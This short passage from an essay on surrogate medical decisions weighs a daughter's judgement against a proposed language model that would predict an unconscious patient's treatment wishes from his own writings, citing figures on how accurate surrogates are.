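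The three considerations can also conflict. Suppose a stroke leaves the translator's father unconscious, and his doctors ask her whether he would want them to continue treatment. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined earlier studies and found that people choosing on a patient's behalf correctly predicted the patient's wishes 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues (2024) have proposed training a language model on a patient's own writings to predict what that patient would want. Nobody has yet shown that this would work better, but if the model were right 80% of the time, it would correctly predict the wishes of 12 more patients in every 100.

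The decision is irreversible, which is a strong reason to use the program. But the decision also needs reasons, which favours letting his daughter decide, because she can tell the doctors what he said when his brother was dying and they can question her about it. She may also feel that she owes it to him to decide, or she may find the decision unbearable and be glad of help. But it is his life, so her wish to decide shouldn't outweigh his wishes about treatment.

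He might still have preferred his daughter to decide, even if she was more likely to get it wrong, and a prediction about his treatment can't show whether he did. While patients can still answer, doctors could ask them who or what should decide for them, along with the usual questions about treatment.
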